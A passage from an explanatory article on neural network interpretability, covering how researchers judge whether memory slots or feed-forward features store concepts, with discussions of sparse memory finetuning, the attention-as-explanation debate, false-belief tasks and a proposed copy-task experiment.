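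| Accuracy of predicting a feature's activity from a written summary | 0.782 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Separation of correlated properties, such as gender and profession | 0.170 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |

In the fourth test, a language model reads texts that activate a feature, summarises what they share and uses the summary to predict where else the feature will be active. The native slots reproduce the layer's output perfectly because they are the layer.

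The scores are close, and the reported uncertainties are often larger than the differences (about ±0.25 for the summary test). But the random layer also scores well on several tests. In the summary test, the autoencoder scores 0.103 above the random layer, while the full set of native slots scores only 0.031 above it. Keeping only the top ten slots raises the native slots' margin to 0.093, but those ten reproduce only 16% of the variation in the layer's output. Native slots are therefore about as easy to summarise as autoencoder features only when most of that variation is left out.

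Another test measured whether editing features could change one fact about an entity, such as the capital of Japan, without changing others. The edits almost always left the other facts unchanged, but they changed the intended fact only about 1% of the time with native slots and 0.2% of the time with the autoencoder. With both methods, having a readable label for a feature was little help in controlling the model.

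Ye and colleagues also had one of their group judge 50 features from each method without knowing which method each feature came from. The judge saw the ten texts that activated each feature most.

| Method | Surface pattern | Concept | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native slots | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Native slots, top 10 | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder | 16 | 11 | 23 |

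A transcoder is a similar network that learns to predict the layer's output from the layer's input. It had the most interpretable features, but mostly because more of its features activated on surface patterns, such as a particular word.

The phrase "nearly as interpretable" compares two methods that both left about 70% of their features unexplained. With only 50 features per method, the true rates could also differ by well over ten percentage points. Geva and colleagues' annotators found a pattern in every slot, probably largely because their criterion was looser. They could list several patterns per slot, each covering as few as three of 25 texts, while Ye and colleagues' judge had to place the whole feature in one category. The two studies also used different models.

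Methods with similar scores can find different features. Ye and colleagues matched each of the 9,216 native slots to the transcoder feature whose value pointed in the most similar direction. Only 527 slots had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.9, and for 41% the best match was below 0.3. Ye and colleagues could not tell whether the transcoder had separated mixtures into simpler parts or found features that the original layer doesn't use. This is a reason to examine the native slots directly when studying what they do.

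### Slots that depend on the token alone

In an ordinary transformer, a slot's input already mixes the current token with its context, which is why researchers have to search a corpus to find out what activates it. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLLM*, designed a model at Apple that avoids this search. Its attention layers work as usual, but every feed-forward layer receives only the current token's original embedding, the vector that represents the token before the model has read any context:

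$$X_{L+1} = X_L + \mathrm{Attn}(X_L) + \mathrm{FFN}_L(X_0)$$

$X_L$ is the model's running representation of the text at layer $L$, and $X_0$ contains the embeddings. A given token activates a given slot equally strongly wherever the token appears. The vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so running each one through a layer once gives a complete list of the tokens that activate each of that layer's slots. The layer's outputs can also be stored in a lookup table outside the graphics processor's memory.

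Jaiswal and colleagues described each token by its coefficients on all the slots of the first layer, then grouped tokens with similar coefficients. The groups were easy to recognise and included punctuation, personal names and places. Grouping also worked well in the other layers, though slightly less well in the middle ones.

However, these are groups of tokens, not slots. They show that names activate similar combinations of slots, which can happen even if no slot is specific to names. The groups may also come from the embeddings, which are the layer's only input and tend to be similar for similar words. Clustering the embeddings themselves would show how much the layer adds.

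The design also limits what the slots can hold. They receive "Oxford" and "Circus" separately, so the attention layers have to combine the two words for any fact about the station. For the same reason, a slot can't respond differently to the two meanings of "bank".

To see what the slots contribute, Jaiswal and colleagues scaled down the output of all the feed-forward layers in a model with about a billion parameters. This reduced accuracy more on recall tasks than on reasoning tasks. Halving the output lowered accuracy from 51.6% to 31.7% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions that they classed as recall. On the tasks they classed as reasoning, accuracy fell from 37.2% to 33.0% on HellaSwag, from 70.2% to 68.0% on PIQA and from 52.3% to 50.1% on Winogrande.

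Some of this contrast comes from the tests. Winogrande questions have two options, and the full model was barely better than chance, so it had almost no accuracy above chance to lose. HellaSwag has four options, which puts chance at 25%. The model lost about a third of its accuracy above 25% on HellaSwag and about three quarters on ARC-Easy, so the contrast remains but is smaller than the raw percentages suggest. LAMBADA, another of the recall tasks, tests prediction of the last word of a passage, which often depends more on the passage than on stored facts.

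The simpler slots make the model worse at predicting text. After training on 50 billion tokens, a version with 737 million parameters had a perplexity of 22.1 on web text, compared with 19.7 for an ordinary transformer of the same size. Even a version with 1,208 million parameters reached only 20.9. Jaiswal and colleagues recovered most of the lost performance by moving part of the feed-forward parameters into a component that does receive context. The variant that came closest to an ordinary model moved 37.5% of them, and the complete token-to-slot list doesn't cover those parameters.

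*Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (Zanarini, Ferrari and Lamma, 2026) replaces the feed-forward layer entirely. Each of the model's 16 layers has 128 slots, called centroids. A layer locates a token among the centroids, selects a destination using a learned table of transitions, and adds the difference between the two positions to the token's vector. Every step can be inspected, but the paper gives little evidence about what the centroids mean. The evidence is mainly routing plots for three short texts (a story, one about politics and one about science).

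Zanarini and colleagues report that the three texts reached the last layer's main destination from disjoint sets of slots. This can't be right, because their counts of 33, 64 and 40 source slots add up to 137, and only 128 slots are available. About 95% of tokens in that layer went to the same destination, so its index gives almost no information about a token. Switching off the memory made the model repeat itself constantly, which shows that the model needs the memory but doesn't show what any centroid stores. The memory model's perplexity was 36.6, compared with 26.9 for an ordinary model with a quarter more parameters.

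### Choosing slots for new facts

Labels and plots describe when a slot is active. A more direct way to study where a model can store a fact is to teach it something new while letting only certain slots change. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) used this method to reduce catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model trains on new material.

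Their model had 1.3 billion parameters before they replaced one feed-forward layer with a table of about a million slots, searched with product keys. Each token reads 128 of them. Training every slot that a new fact activates still caused forgetting, because some of those slots probably help with grammar or other general tasks. Lin and colleagues therefore looked for slots that the new fact uses heavily and other text uses rarely. They borrowed a formula called TF-IDF, which search engines use to find the words that distinguish a document:

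$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\cdot\log\frac{|B|+1}{b(i)+1}$$

Here $c(i)$ is the number of times the model reads slot $i$ on the current batch of training text, $|B|$ is the number of background batches, and $b(i)$ is the number of those batches on which the model reads the slot at least once. The background was 1,000 batches of ordinary web text.

Suppose one slot receives 1% of a batch's reads but appears in 900 background batches. Its score is 0.01 × log(1001/901), or about 0.001. Another slot receives only 0.2% of the reads but appears in four background batches, so its score is 0.002 × log(1001/5), or about 0.011, ten times as much. The method would train the second slot first, although the first receives five times as many reads.

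At each step, all the slots read for the batch contribute to the model's output, but training changes only the values of the highest-scoring slots. The keys and the rest of the model stay fixed.

### Learning and forgetting

Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, using a batch of paraphrases for each fact and changing 500 slots at a time. They then tested it on Natural Questions, a set of other factual questions. They compared the method with full finetuning, which trains every weight, and with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights that affect every token.

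| Method | Fall in Natural Questions score |
|---|---|
| Full finetuning | 89% |
| LoRA | 71% |
| Sparse memory finetuning | 11% |

The F1 score measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. The sparse method learned the new facts at least as well as the other two. The starting scores were low, at about 0.14 for the ordinary model, so the percentages describe losses from a small base. In a second experiment, the model learned from 1,824 Wikipedia passages, with 10,000 slots changing at a time. The sparse method again matched the others on the target questions and forgot less.

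Each method in the table used the optimiser (the procedure that turns errors into weight changes) that worked best for it, which was plain gradient descent for the sparse method and AdamW for the other two. This difference doesn't fully explain why the sparse method forgot less, because it still forgot less when all three used AdamW. Plain gradient descent made the other two learn less.

The choice of slots affected both learning and forgetting. When slots were ranked only by how often the model read them for the new fact, updating 500 slots gave similar learning but more forgetting. With 50 slots, the model also learned clearly less well under this simpler ranking. Using the trivia questions themselves as the background increased forgetting, because the formula then no longer protected slots used for other kinds of text.

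"Sparse" refers only to each step. Over a whole run, 1,000 facts with 500 slots each would change half the table if no two facts shared a slot. The experiments don't show what would happen after many thousands of facts, when new facts would increasingly have to reuse slots that hold earlier ones.

In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) added memory tables to an existing model with half a billion parameters and tried a different score, based on how surprising a slot's use is compared with the background. The score is $p\log(p/q)$, where $p$ is the slot's share of the batch's reads and $q$ is its share of background use. They estimated $q$ from the same background counts that TF-IDF uses, so the new score differs from TF-IDF only in giving extra weight to slots with a large share of the current reads.

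TF-IDF preserved Natural Questions performance better when the model trained on trivia questions, while the new score gave more stable results on a different set of factual questions. Goyal and colleagues explain this partly by a constraint that keeps the model close to the background distribution, but their score only ranks slots and doesn't impose that constraint. These small experiments are better evidence for sparse updates than for either way of choosing slots.

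### Where the new facts are held

Lin and colleagues trained only the selected values, so whatever the model learned must be in the changes to those values. This is stronger evidence of where content is stored than a label based on a slot's strongest inputs. To estimate how many slots a fact involves, they collected the slots that the model read for every paraphrase of the fact and also for the question about it. This set, which they called the core set, usually contained 100 to 500 slots. They also found the smallest number of trainable slots, among the settings they tried, that let the model answer the question.

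| Fact | Core set | Slots needed |
|---|---|---|
| How long the swimmer Michelle Smith-de Bruin was banned | 477 | 25 |
| The name of the cat in *Rising Damp* | 169 | 25 |
| The first US-born winner of golf's British Open | 193 | 100 |

A new fact can therefore fit into a tiny fraction of the table, though in these examples it always takes more than one slot. Each value contains 1,024 numbers, so even with 25 slots, training can adjust 25,600 numbers. The core set is probably larger than necessary because the paraphrases and the question may share some slots for reasons unrelated to the fact, such as similar grammar.

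The slots that TF-IDF selected tended to be active at the same words as the core set, often at the ends of names, although the question was not an input to the formula. This suggests that the model retrieves the fact once the text so far identifies the person or thing. Lin and colleagues observed the overlap by inspecting examples, however, and did not measure it.

A fact's location also depends on how researchers train the model. The model learned about as well when they chose 500 slots by raw read counts, even though this presumably selected a partly different set. The same fact can thus be stored in different slots, so finding it in one set doesn't mean it had to be there. The changed values also don't contain the whole answer in a form that would work elsewhere, because the model needs the fixed keys to retrieve them and later layers to turn them into words.

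Facts from the original training may be distributed differently, because that training adjusted every layer at once. Even for the new facts, Lin and colleagues don't report testing whether restoring a fact's slots to their old values makes the model forget only that fact.

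## Why a slot's activation pattern may not be a stored concept

Lin and colleagues could say where the model had stored a new fact because they had allowed only a few slots to change. Most claims about slots rest on weaker evidence, such as a plot of the weightings showing that slot 17 is active whenever a certain kind of input arrives. Even if the plot is accurate, slot 17 may not store the matching concept.

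### Slot numbers are arbitrary

Take a network that chooses slots only by comparing a key with their contents. Reorder the table so that slot $i$ now holds what slot $\pi(i)$ held before, where $\pi$ is any rearrangement of the indices. A slot's similarity to the key depends on its contents and not on its position, so the weights move with the contents:

$$\mathbf{m}'(i)=\mathbf{m}(\pi(i)),\qquad w'(i)=w(\pi(i))$$

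$$\mathbf{r}'=\sum_i w(\pi(i))\,\mathbf{m}(\pi(i))=\sum_j w(j)\,\mathbf{m}(j)=\mathbf{r}$$

Reordering the slots doesn't change the read vector, because the sum has the same terms in a different order. Each slot's contents also get the same update in their new position, because the head applies the same erase and add vectors to every slot, scaled only by the slot's weight. The reordered network therefore gives identical outputs at every step, although its heatmap looks different. A table of 128 slots has 128!, or about 4 × 10²¹⁵, possible orders.

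With pure content addressing, if all the slots start with the same contents, they match every key equally well, receive the same writes and stay identical, so the table works like a single slot. Something else has to distinguish the slots at the beginning, such as different starting contents, a starting weighting focused on one slot, or a rule for picking free slots.

The neural Turing machine of Graves and colleagues adds circular shifts to content addressing. These shifts remove most of the freedom to reorder slots, because it now matters which slot follows which. Suppose three slots hold the numbers A = 5, B = 2 and C = −1, and the key gives them weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The table compares three slot orders, with and without a shift of one slot forward.

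| Order of the slots | Read without a shift | Read after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| B, A, C | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| C, A, B | 3.8 | 1.7 |

Swapping A and B changes what a shifted read returns, but rotating the whole table does not. A network with shifts therefore has only as many equivalent slot orders as it has slots, and only if the starting contents and starting weightings rotate too. Training could also produce the mirror image, with heads that move backward instead of forward. In the differentiable neural computer, any slot order is equivalent because the usage values and temporal links move with the slots. Only the rule for breaking ties between equally free slots depends on the index.

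"Slot 17 stores the first vector" may be true of one trained network but not another. The sequence-reversing network of Wang and colleagues began writing at slot 17, but nothing in the task favours that slot, and another training run could learn the same procedure starting at slot 4. Averaging heatmaps over training runs can therefore hide a pattern that is clear in every run. If ten networks each produce a sharp diagonal starting at a different slot, the average is a grey blur. Rotating each plot to a common starting point before averaging avoids this.

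Slots keep their roles from one input to the next if they have learned addresses or stay fixed after training. But training can assign those roles to slots in any order, so a slot's index identifies its role only within one trained network.

### One item in several slots, several items in one

A read returns a weighted sum of slots, and the rest of the network receives only that sum. If a head always reads two slots together with weights of 0.5, training does not directly favor making either slot meaningful by itself. Suppose the correct read vector is (1, 0.6). The slots could hold (3, −1) and (−1, 2.2), or (0, 4) and (2, −2.8), or any other pair with the same average. A decoder that works on the read vector may therefore fail on each slot separately. This is likely when a fact is spread over many slots, like the facts Lin and colleagues taught their model.

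Deleting slots one at a time can miss an item that is stored twice. If two slots both hold (1, 0.6) and the head finds them by content, deleting one moves most of the weight to the other, and the read hardly changes. Someone who restores each slot before deleting the next would conclude that neither matters, even though deleting both would remove the item.

A slot can also hold several items. Repeated writes can leave a mixture, as in the earlier overwriting example, but a network can also keep items separate within a slot. In the copy task of Graves and colleagues, each input had eight bits and each slot had 20 entries. Every entry has its own erase value, so a network could store one vector in entries 1 to 8 and the next in entries 9 to 16 of the same slot. The write head would stay on each slot for two steps before moving on, and the write plot would look like a staircase. Labelling each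 slot with the input at its latest write would miss half of the stored vectors.

If a network packs several concepts into one slot, as it can with bit vectors, the slot will be active for unrelated inputs. For example, a slot might record a person's location in some entries and an object's owner in others. Its weighting would rise for both kinds of sentence, but a researcher who looked only at the sentences with the highest weightings might see just one kind.

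### Information that bypasses the memory

A network can also answer correctly without using the slot that looks responsible. Csordás and Schmidhuber give the output equation of the differentiable neural computer, which has a term for the controller and a term for the memory. With $\mathbf{h}_t$ for the controller's output, $\mathbf{r}^r_t$ for the vector returned by read head $r$, and $W$ and $U_r$ for learned matrices, it is

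$$\mathbf{y}_t = W\mathbf{h}_t + \sum_r U_r\,\mathbf{r}^r_t$$

Suppose the controller gives "garden" a score of 3 and "kitchen" a score of 0, while the memory can change each score by at most 1. The answer is "garden" whatever the slots contain. The head may still read the slot about the garden with a weight of 0.97, and a plot of the read weights would seem to explain the answer perfectly.

The memory network of Sukhbaatar and colleagues can bypass its memory in a different way. Grant, Nematzadeh and Griffiths (2017) explain in *How Can Memory-Augmented Neural Networks Pass a False-Belief Task?* that the network adds the question's vector to the vector it reads from memory before choosing an answer. If the milk is in the kitchen in most training stories, the words "Where is the milk?" already favour "kitchen".

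Setting the memory term to zero in the output equation would not fully test for a bypass, because the controller also receives the vectors read at the previous step. Material from a slot can therefore enter $\mathbf{h}_t$ and reach the output one or more steps later. For the bAbI questions, Csordás and Schmidhuber inserted three blank steps before each answer so that the network could look up one clue and use it to find the next. The decisive read may then happen before the answer step, while the weighting at the answer step falls on something unimportant. To cut off the memory, a researcher has to remove the reads from both the controller's input and the output, and has to look at the weightings at every step.

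La Rosa and colleagues ran the reverse test on their story network. They removed the controller's direct contribution, and the network kept most of its accuracy. The memory was therefore enough for most answers, but the controller might have been enough for many of them too.

### Position markers and leftover contents

The memory plots of Graves and colleagues include slots that help the network navigate its memory, such as the one that apparently sends the head back to the start of a sequence in repeat copying. They also note that a feedforward controller can imitate a recurrent one by reading and writing the same slot at every step. A slot used as a scratchpad in this way would be bright throughout the plot and correlate with almost anything that changes slowly, even though its contents would be different at every step.

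If slot 12 is active whenever the third sentence of a story mentions a city, it could be responding to the sentence's position or to its topic. A researcher can test this by varying the two separately, using one set of stories with an animal in the third sentence and another with the city in the fifth. The slot marks a position if it responds to the third sentence whatever the topic, but it may have something to do with cities if it responds to the city in the fifth sentence instead. Ordinary test data often can't separate the two explanations, because stories written from templates tend to put the same kinds of sentence in the same places.

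A network can keep reading a slot's leftover contents long after they have stopped being useful. In Csordás and Schmidhuber's repeated copying task, a network with 16 slots had to copy up to 14 sequences of up to eight vectors each. In the longest case, it stored 112 vectors, an average of seven per slot. If a lookup splits its weight equally between the current sequence's tagged slot and a freed slot, the read is the average of the right vector and an outdated one.

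Their remedy of wiping freed slots depends on a detail of how programs compute cosine similarity. Shrinking a vector doesn't change its direction, so in exact arithmetic a slot scaled down to almost nothing would match the key as well as before. When programs compare the key $\mathbf{k}$ with slot $i$, they add a small constant $\epsilon$ to avoid dividing by zero:

$$K[\mathbf{k},\mathbf{m}(i)]=\frac{\mathbf{k}\cdot\mathbf{m}(i)}{\epsilon+\lVert\mathbf{k}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{m}(i)\rVert}$$

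If $\epsilon$ is one millionth and the key has length 1, a slot that points in the key's direction still has a similarity of 0.9999 when its length has shrunk to 0.01. At a length of one millionth, the similarity is 0.5, and the slot drops out of the search only below that length. Csordás and Schmidhuber say the network's free gates are close enough to 1 in practice for wiped slots to drop out. But a partly wiped slot could receive a high read weight while contributing almost nothing to the read.

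They report zero error for a network trained with both wiping and sharper temporal links. This is good evidence that leftover content in freed slots makes the task harder to learn, but weaker evidence about what that content did in any particular original network. Testing that would require wiping the freed slots of that network and running it again.

### A high read weight without influence

Each slot adds its weight multiplied by its contents to a read. If a head puts 0.9 of its weight on a slot that holds (0.01, 0.02) and 0.1 on one that holds (3, −2), it returns (0.309, −0.182). Nearly all of this comes from the slot with the lower weight.

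A slot can contribute heavily to the read vector without affecting the answer, because the layers after the read can ignore that contribution. For example, if the output matrix uses only the first entry of the read vector, a slot holding (0, 5) can't directly change the answer at any weight. A sharp peak on one slot also makes no practical difference when all the slots hold nearly the same vector, because every weighting then returns nearly the same read.

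For the differentiable neural computer, the output equation gives a better number to plot than the read weighting. The direct contribution of slot $i$ to the output scores is

$$\mathbf{c}_t(i)=\sum_r U_r\,w^r_t(i)\,\mathbf{m}_t(i)$$

These contributions sum exactly to the memory term. Each has one entry per possible answer, so it shows which answers' scores a slot raises relative to the others. A slot that raises every score equally has no effect on the choice. The formula leaves out any effect that passes through the controller. It also covers only the read that took place, so it doesn't show what would happen if the slot were missing and the head moved its weight elsewhere.

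### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers have debated this problem at length in work on attention. In a typical text classifier of the late 2010s, a recurrent network produced one hidden vector per word, an attention layer gave each vector a weight, and the classifier used the weighted sum. If each hidden vector counts as a slot, the attention weights are a read weighting. Many papers presented heatmaps of these weights as explanations.

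Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested that practice on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, which estimates how the output responds to a small change in the word, and how much the output changed when they left the word out. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. On IMDb, a collection of film reviews, the average τ was 0.37 for gradients and about 0.3 for leaving words out.

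On three kinds of bAbI question, the average agreement between attention weights and gradients was only 0.17 to 0.30 for recurrent models, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 for simpler models that processed each word separately before averaging. Jain and Wallace think this is because each recurrent hidden vector may contain information from the whole text, so a weight on one word's vector isn't a weight on that word alone. A recurrent controller creates the same difficulty for memory slots. However, Jain and Wallace's recurrent models answered only 48% and 62% of questions correctly on the two harder kinds, so those results partly describe models that hadn't learned the task.

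Jain and Wallace then kept the hidden vectors fixed and changed the attention weights. For one negative film review, the model's weights were concentrated on "waste", but another set concentrated on "was" gave the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the weights for that review changed the output by a median of only 0.006. In every dataset, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged, and they often found them. The clearest exception was recognising diabetes from hospital notes, where a few words strongly indicate the disease. Changing the weights did change the prediction for patients the model classed as diabetic.

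Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison with other importance measures but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had found new weights for each text separately, without showing that any trained model would produce them. A yes-or-no classifier also reduces an average of 179 words per film review to one number, so it isn't surprising that many weightings give the same result.

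They ran four tests of their own. They forced the classifier to weight all words equally, to see whether it needed attention. They trained eight models from different random starting values to measure how much attention normally varies. They trained a whole adversarial model to imitate the original's predictions with different attention weights. Finally, they gave various sets of weights to a simpler model that sees each word without its context, to see which weights helped it most. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

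| Dataset | Original model, learned weights | Original model, equal weights | Simple model, equal weights | Simple model, original's weights | Simple model, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST (film-review sentences) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

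On two news datasets, equal weights lowered the score by less than 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both datasets because attention can't explain a decision the model can make without it. On three of the other four datasets, the original weights helped the simple model much more than the adversary's weights did. They conclude that trained attention contains real information about which words matter.

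That conclusion is reasonable, but the simple model tests whether the weights mark useful words, not whether the original model relied on those words. The diabetes comparison is also weaker than it looks, because the adversary at that setting was a worse classifier than the original, with an F1 score of 0.690. On IMDb the adversary scored 0.905, as high as the original, so its failure as a guide there is stronger evidence. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that adversarial weights exist for some tasks, which should worry anyone looking for a single true explanation of a decision. For them, the answer depends on whether the explanation must be faithful, reflecting what the model actually used, or only plausible to a reader.

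The dispute has since moved toward interventions. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argued that researchers who want to know how important input words are should use methods designed to measure that. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists two methods that have become standard for transformers. One combines attention weights across all layers, and the other passes the output score backward through the network. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (January 2026) holds that attention weights can't establish causes without an intervention. It cites a 2019 study in which removing heads showed that those with high weights on neighbouring words were among the least important. In the same study, heads for rare words had lower average weights but were essential for unusual inputs.

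According to *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), researchers still disagree about how much attention counts as evidence. The paper shifts 16–24% of the attention in language models and checks whether their behaviour changes in the predicted direction. This is a better test than asking whether a different attention heatmap could exist, because the prediction can turn out to be wrong.

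How far the criticism applies to a memory plot depends on the task. If the slots in a copying network hold the binary input vectors themselves, only a weighting focused on the right slot, or on exact copies of it, returns the right vector. An average of zeros and ones equals 0 or 1 only if all the numbers are the same, so no mixture of different binary vectors can equal one of them. The outputs tolerate some error, so the weighting can vary a little, but far less than in a sentiment classifier. A read plot for copying is therefore much stronger evidence than an attention map over a film review.

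### Questions about false beliefs

Read weightings can also be useful when a model reaches high accuracy through a shortcut. Grant and colleagues tested the memory network of Sukhbaatar and colleagues on stories modelled on a psychological test for children. Sally puts milk in the pantry and leaves, Anne moves it to the fridge, and Sally returns. A child who understands that Sally still believes the milk is in the pantry will say that she will look there.

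After training on stories that stated Sally's beliefs outright, the network passed this test, but it failed when Sally stayed and watched Anne move the milk. Grant and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to find the sentence that mentions Sally and a container. In both test stories that sentence is "Sally placed the milk in the pantry", which gives the right answer only if Sally missed the move.

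Each slot in this network holds one known sentence, so their suggestion implies that the read weight should fall on the sentence about Sally and the pantry in both stories. A network that kept track of what Sally saw would also need the sentences about her leaving and about Anne moving the milk. A plot of the read weights could distinguish these two possibilities, although the caveats about influence, including the added question vector, still apply.

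Grant and colleagues also built a version with a separate memory for each character, containing only the events that the character witnessed, and plotted how the model divided its attention among the memories. This version performed better. "Sally's memory" is an accurate name in that design because they decided what went into it. The name would not be justified for an ordinary slot just because the slot is active when Sally is absent.

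*Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues, 2018) reports a more surprising pattern with a larger set of questions. Some questions asked where Sally would look, and others asked where Anne thought Sally would look. The paper also added stories in which Sally returns and sees the new location after Anne has left, so Anne is wrong about Sally's belief. The correct answer is either the milk's first or second location.

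| Question | Sally stays | Sally leaves | Sally leaves, then returns unseen by Anne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where will Sally look? | Second | First | Second |
| Where does Anne think Sally will look? | Second | First | First |

People find the question about Anne harder than the one about Sally. But in the version with one story at a time, the memory network's median accuracy was close to 100% on the question about Anne and only about 50% on the question about Sally in the two kinds of story where she leaves. The table suggests this is because, in the published example stories, the answer to the question about Anne is the first location whenever "Sally exited the kitchen" appears, so that sentence is enough to answer it. The question about Sally also requires knowing whether she came back.

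Nematzadeh and colleagues tested a similar explanation by changing the data so that the question about Sally had the same answer in both kinds of story where she leaves. Median accuracy rose to almost 100%. The network could apparently distinguish two kinds of story but not all three.

Even if the slot for "Sally exited the kitchen" were always bright in a plot when the network correctly answered the question about Anne, it would be wrong to call it the slot for Anne's belief about Sally. For the question about Sally, the same slot would also have to represent a false belief that Sally no longer holds. The results also varied widely with the random starting values of training, so a read plot from one successful network may not describe the others.

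### What would justify the word "concept"

The different failures suggest four conditions for saying that a slot stores a concept, such as "city":

1. On inputs that played no part in choosing the label, the slot is active for cities and inactive for everything else.
2. A decoder can recover the concept from the slot's contents and does better than suitable controls.
3. Deleting the contents, or swapping them for contents that represent something else, changes the output in a way the researcher predicted beforehand.
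4. The same treatment of randomly chosen slots does not have that effect.

The first condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Suppose 2% of sentences mention a city, and a slot is active for 95% of those and 5% of the rest. Only 28% of the sentences that activate the slot then mention a city. A researcher should therefore report both the share of city sentences that activate the slot and the share of activating sentences that mention a city. Looking only at the inputs that activate the slot most strongly gives neither number.

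A slot in a rewritable table can store something important without meeting the first condition. The copying network's fourth slot is active for whatever vector arrives fourth. It works like a variable in a program, whose value changes from run to run. Any concept lies in a recurring pattern in the contents, not in the slot. Slots with learned addresses or fixed values could more plausibly store a permanent concept.

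*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that predicts the effects of interventions within a stated tolerance, where the interventions produce states that training prepared the model for. If an intervention produces some other kind of state, a large effect may only show that the network can't handle it. Replacing a slot's contents with something the same network wrote for a different input is therefore usually better than replacing them with zeros.

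Setting a slot to zero can also change which slots the network reads. In *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026) set the attention keys of important words to zero in several language models and describe this as preventing other words from attending to them. But a zero key gives a match score of 0, which softmax turns into a positive weight. If the original score was negative, zeroing the key can increase the attention. An emptied slot in a neural Turing machine also gets a positive weight. When the key strength is 1 and the best match has a similarity of 0.9, the empty slot gets about 40% of the best slot's weight, but at a strength of 20 its weight is negligible.

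As a better control, they also zeroed the keys of an equal number of randomly chosen words, to see how much damage any such change does. Choosing random memory slots as controls requires similar care, because deleting a slot that the network never reads does nothing. The fairest controls have about the same read weight as the slot under study, and contents of about the same size.

In another experiment, Dinh and colleagues swapped the attention values between prompts of equal length that called for different answers. The models then tended to answer as if they had received the other prompt, which supports the idea that values carry the retrieved content. But the swap replaced the values of every word in the prompt, so it doesn't show which word's value held the answer.

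Among interventions on a separate memory, Fountzoulas's removal of single facts comes closest to meeting the last two conditions. Removing a fact damaged recall of that fact and left recall of the others almost unchanged. However, the memory he used is one long vector without slots, so the result applies to a pattern written into memory rather than to a slot.

### An experiment on the copy task

The copy task suits a full test because the correct output is known bit by bit. Suppose a trained neural Turing machine writes ten vectors to slots 1 to 10. The proposed experiment asks whether slot 4 holds the fourth vector:

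1. Run the network on 500 new sequences and confirm from the write weightings and add vectors that it writes to slot 4 at the fourth step.
2. Pause each run after the end marker, before the first output.
3. Replace the contents of slot 4 with what the network wrote there for a different sequence, the donor.
4. Continue the run and compare every output with both sequences.
5. Restore the original contents and repeat the run with slots 4 and 7 exchanged instead.

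| Hypothesis | Result of the donor's contents in slot 4 | Result of exchanging slots 4 and 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 4 holds vector 4, and the head moves by shifts | Only output 4 changes, to the donor's fourth vector | Outputs 4 and 7 trade places |
| Slot 4 holds vector 4 and a position marker, and the head searches for the marker | Only output 4 changes, to the donor's fourth vector | No change, because each marker moves with its vector |
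| The controller holds the vectors | No change | No change |
| Vector 4 is spread over slots 4 and 5 | Output 4 matches the donor only in part | Several outputs contain errors |
| Slot 4 holds vectors 4 and 5 | Outputs 4 and 5 both change to the donor's | More than two outputs change |

The marker hypothesis predicts that exchanging slots changes nothing, because a network that finds slots purely by content isn't affected by their order (the permutation argument). An exchange therefore can't distinguish such a network from one whose controller ignores the memory, but inserting the donor's contents can.

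A random eight-bit vector has a 1 in 256 chance of exactly matching the donor's fourth vector, so about two exact matches would occur in 500 sequences even if the slot had no influence. This count should exclude pairs in which the original and the donor share the same fourth vector, but those pairs are a useful control because exchanging their slot contents should leave all ten outputs unchanged. If any output changes, either the slot also holds information about the rest of the sequence or the replacement itself disturbs the network. The same replacement in an unused slot should have no effect, and in slot 9 it should change only output 9.

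Sequence length also matters. In experiments by Graves and colleagues, an LSTM without external memory copied up to 20 vectors almost perfectly, so an LSTM controller might keep ten vectors in its own state. Repeating the test with 50 vectors would make that much less likely, and using a feedforward controller would avoid the problem because it has no recurrent state.

Slot 1 needs a separate prediction because Graves and colleagues think the head returns to the start of the sequence by content lookup. If they are right, swapping the contents of slots 1 and 5 should send the head to slot 5, where it would output vector 1 and then continue with vectors 6 through 10. If the head instead returns to a remembered position, the output should begin with vectors 5, 2, 3, 4 and 1.
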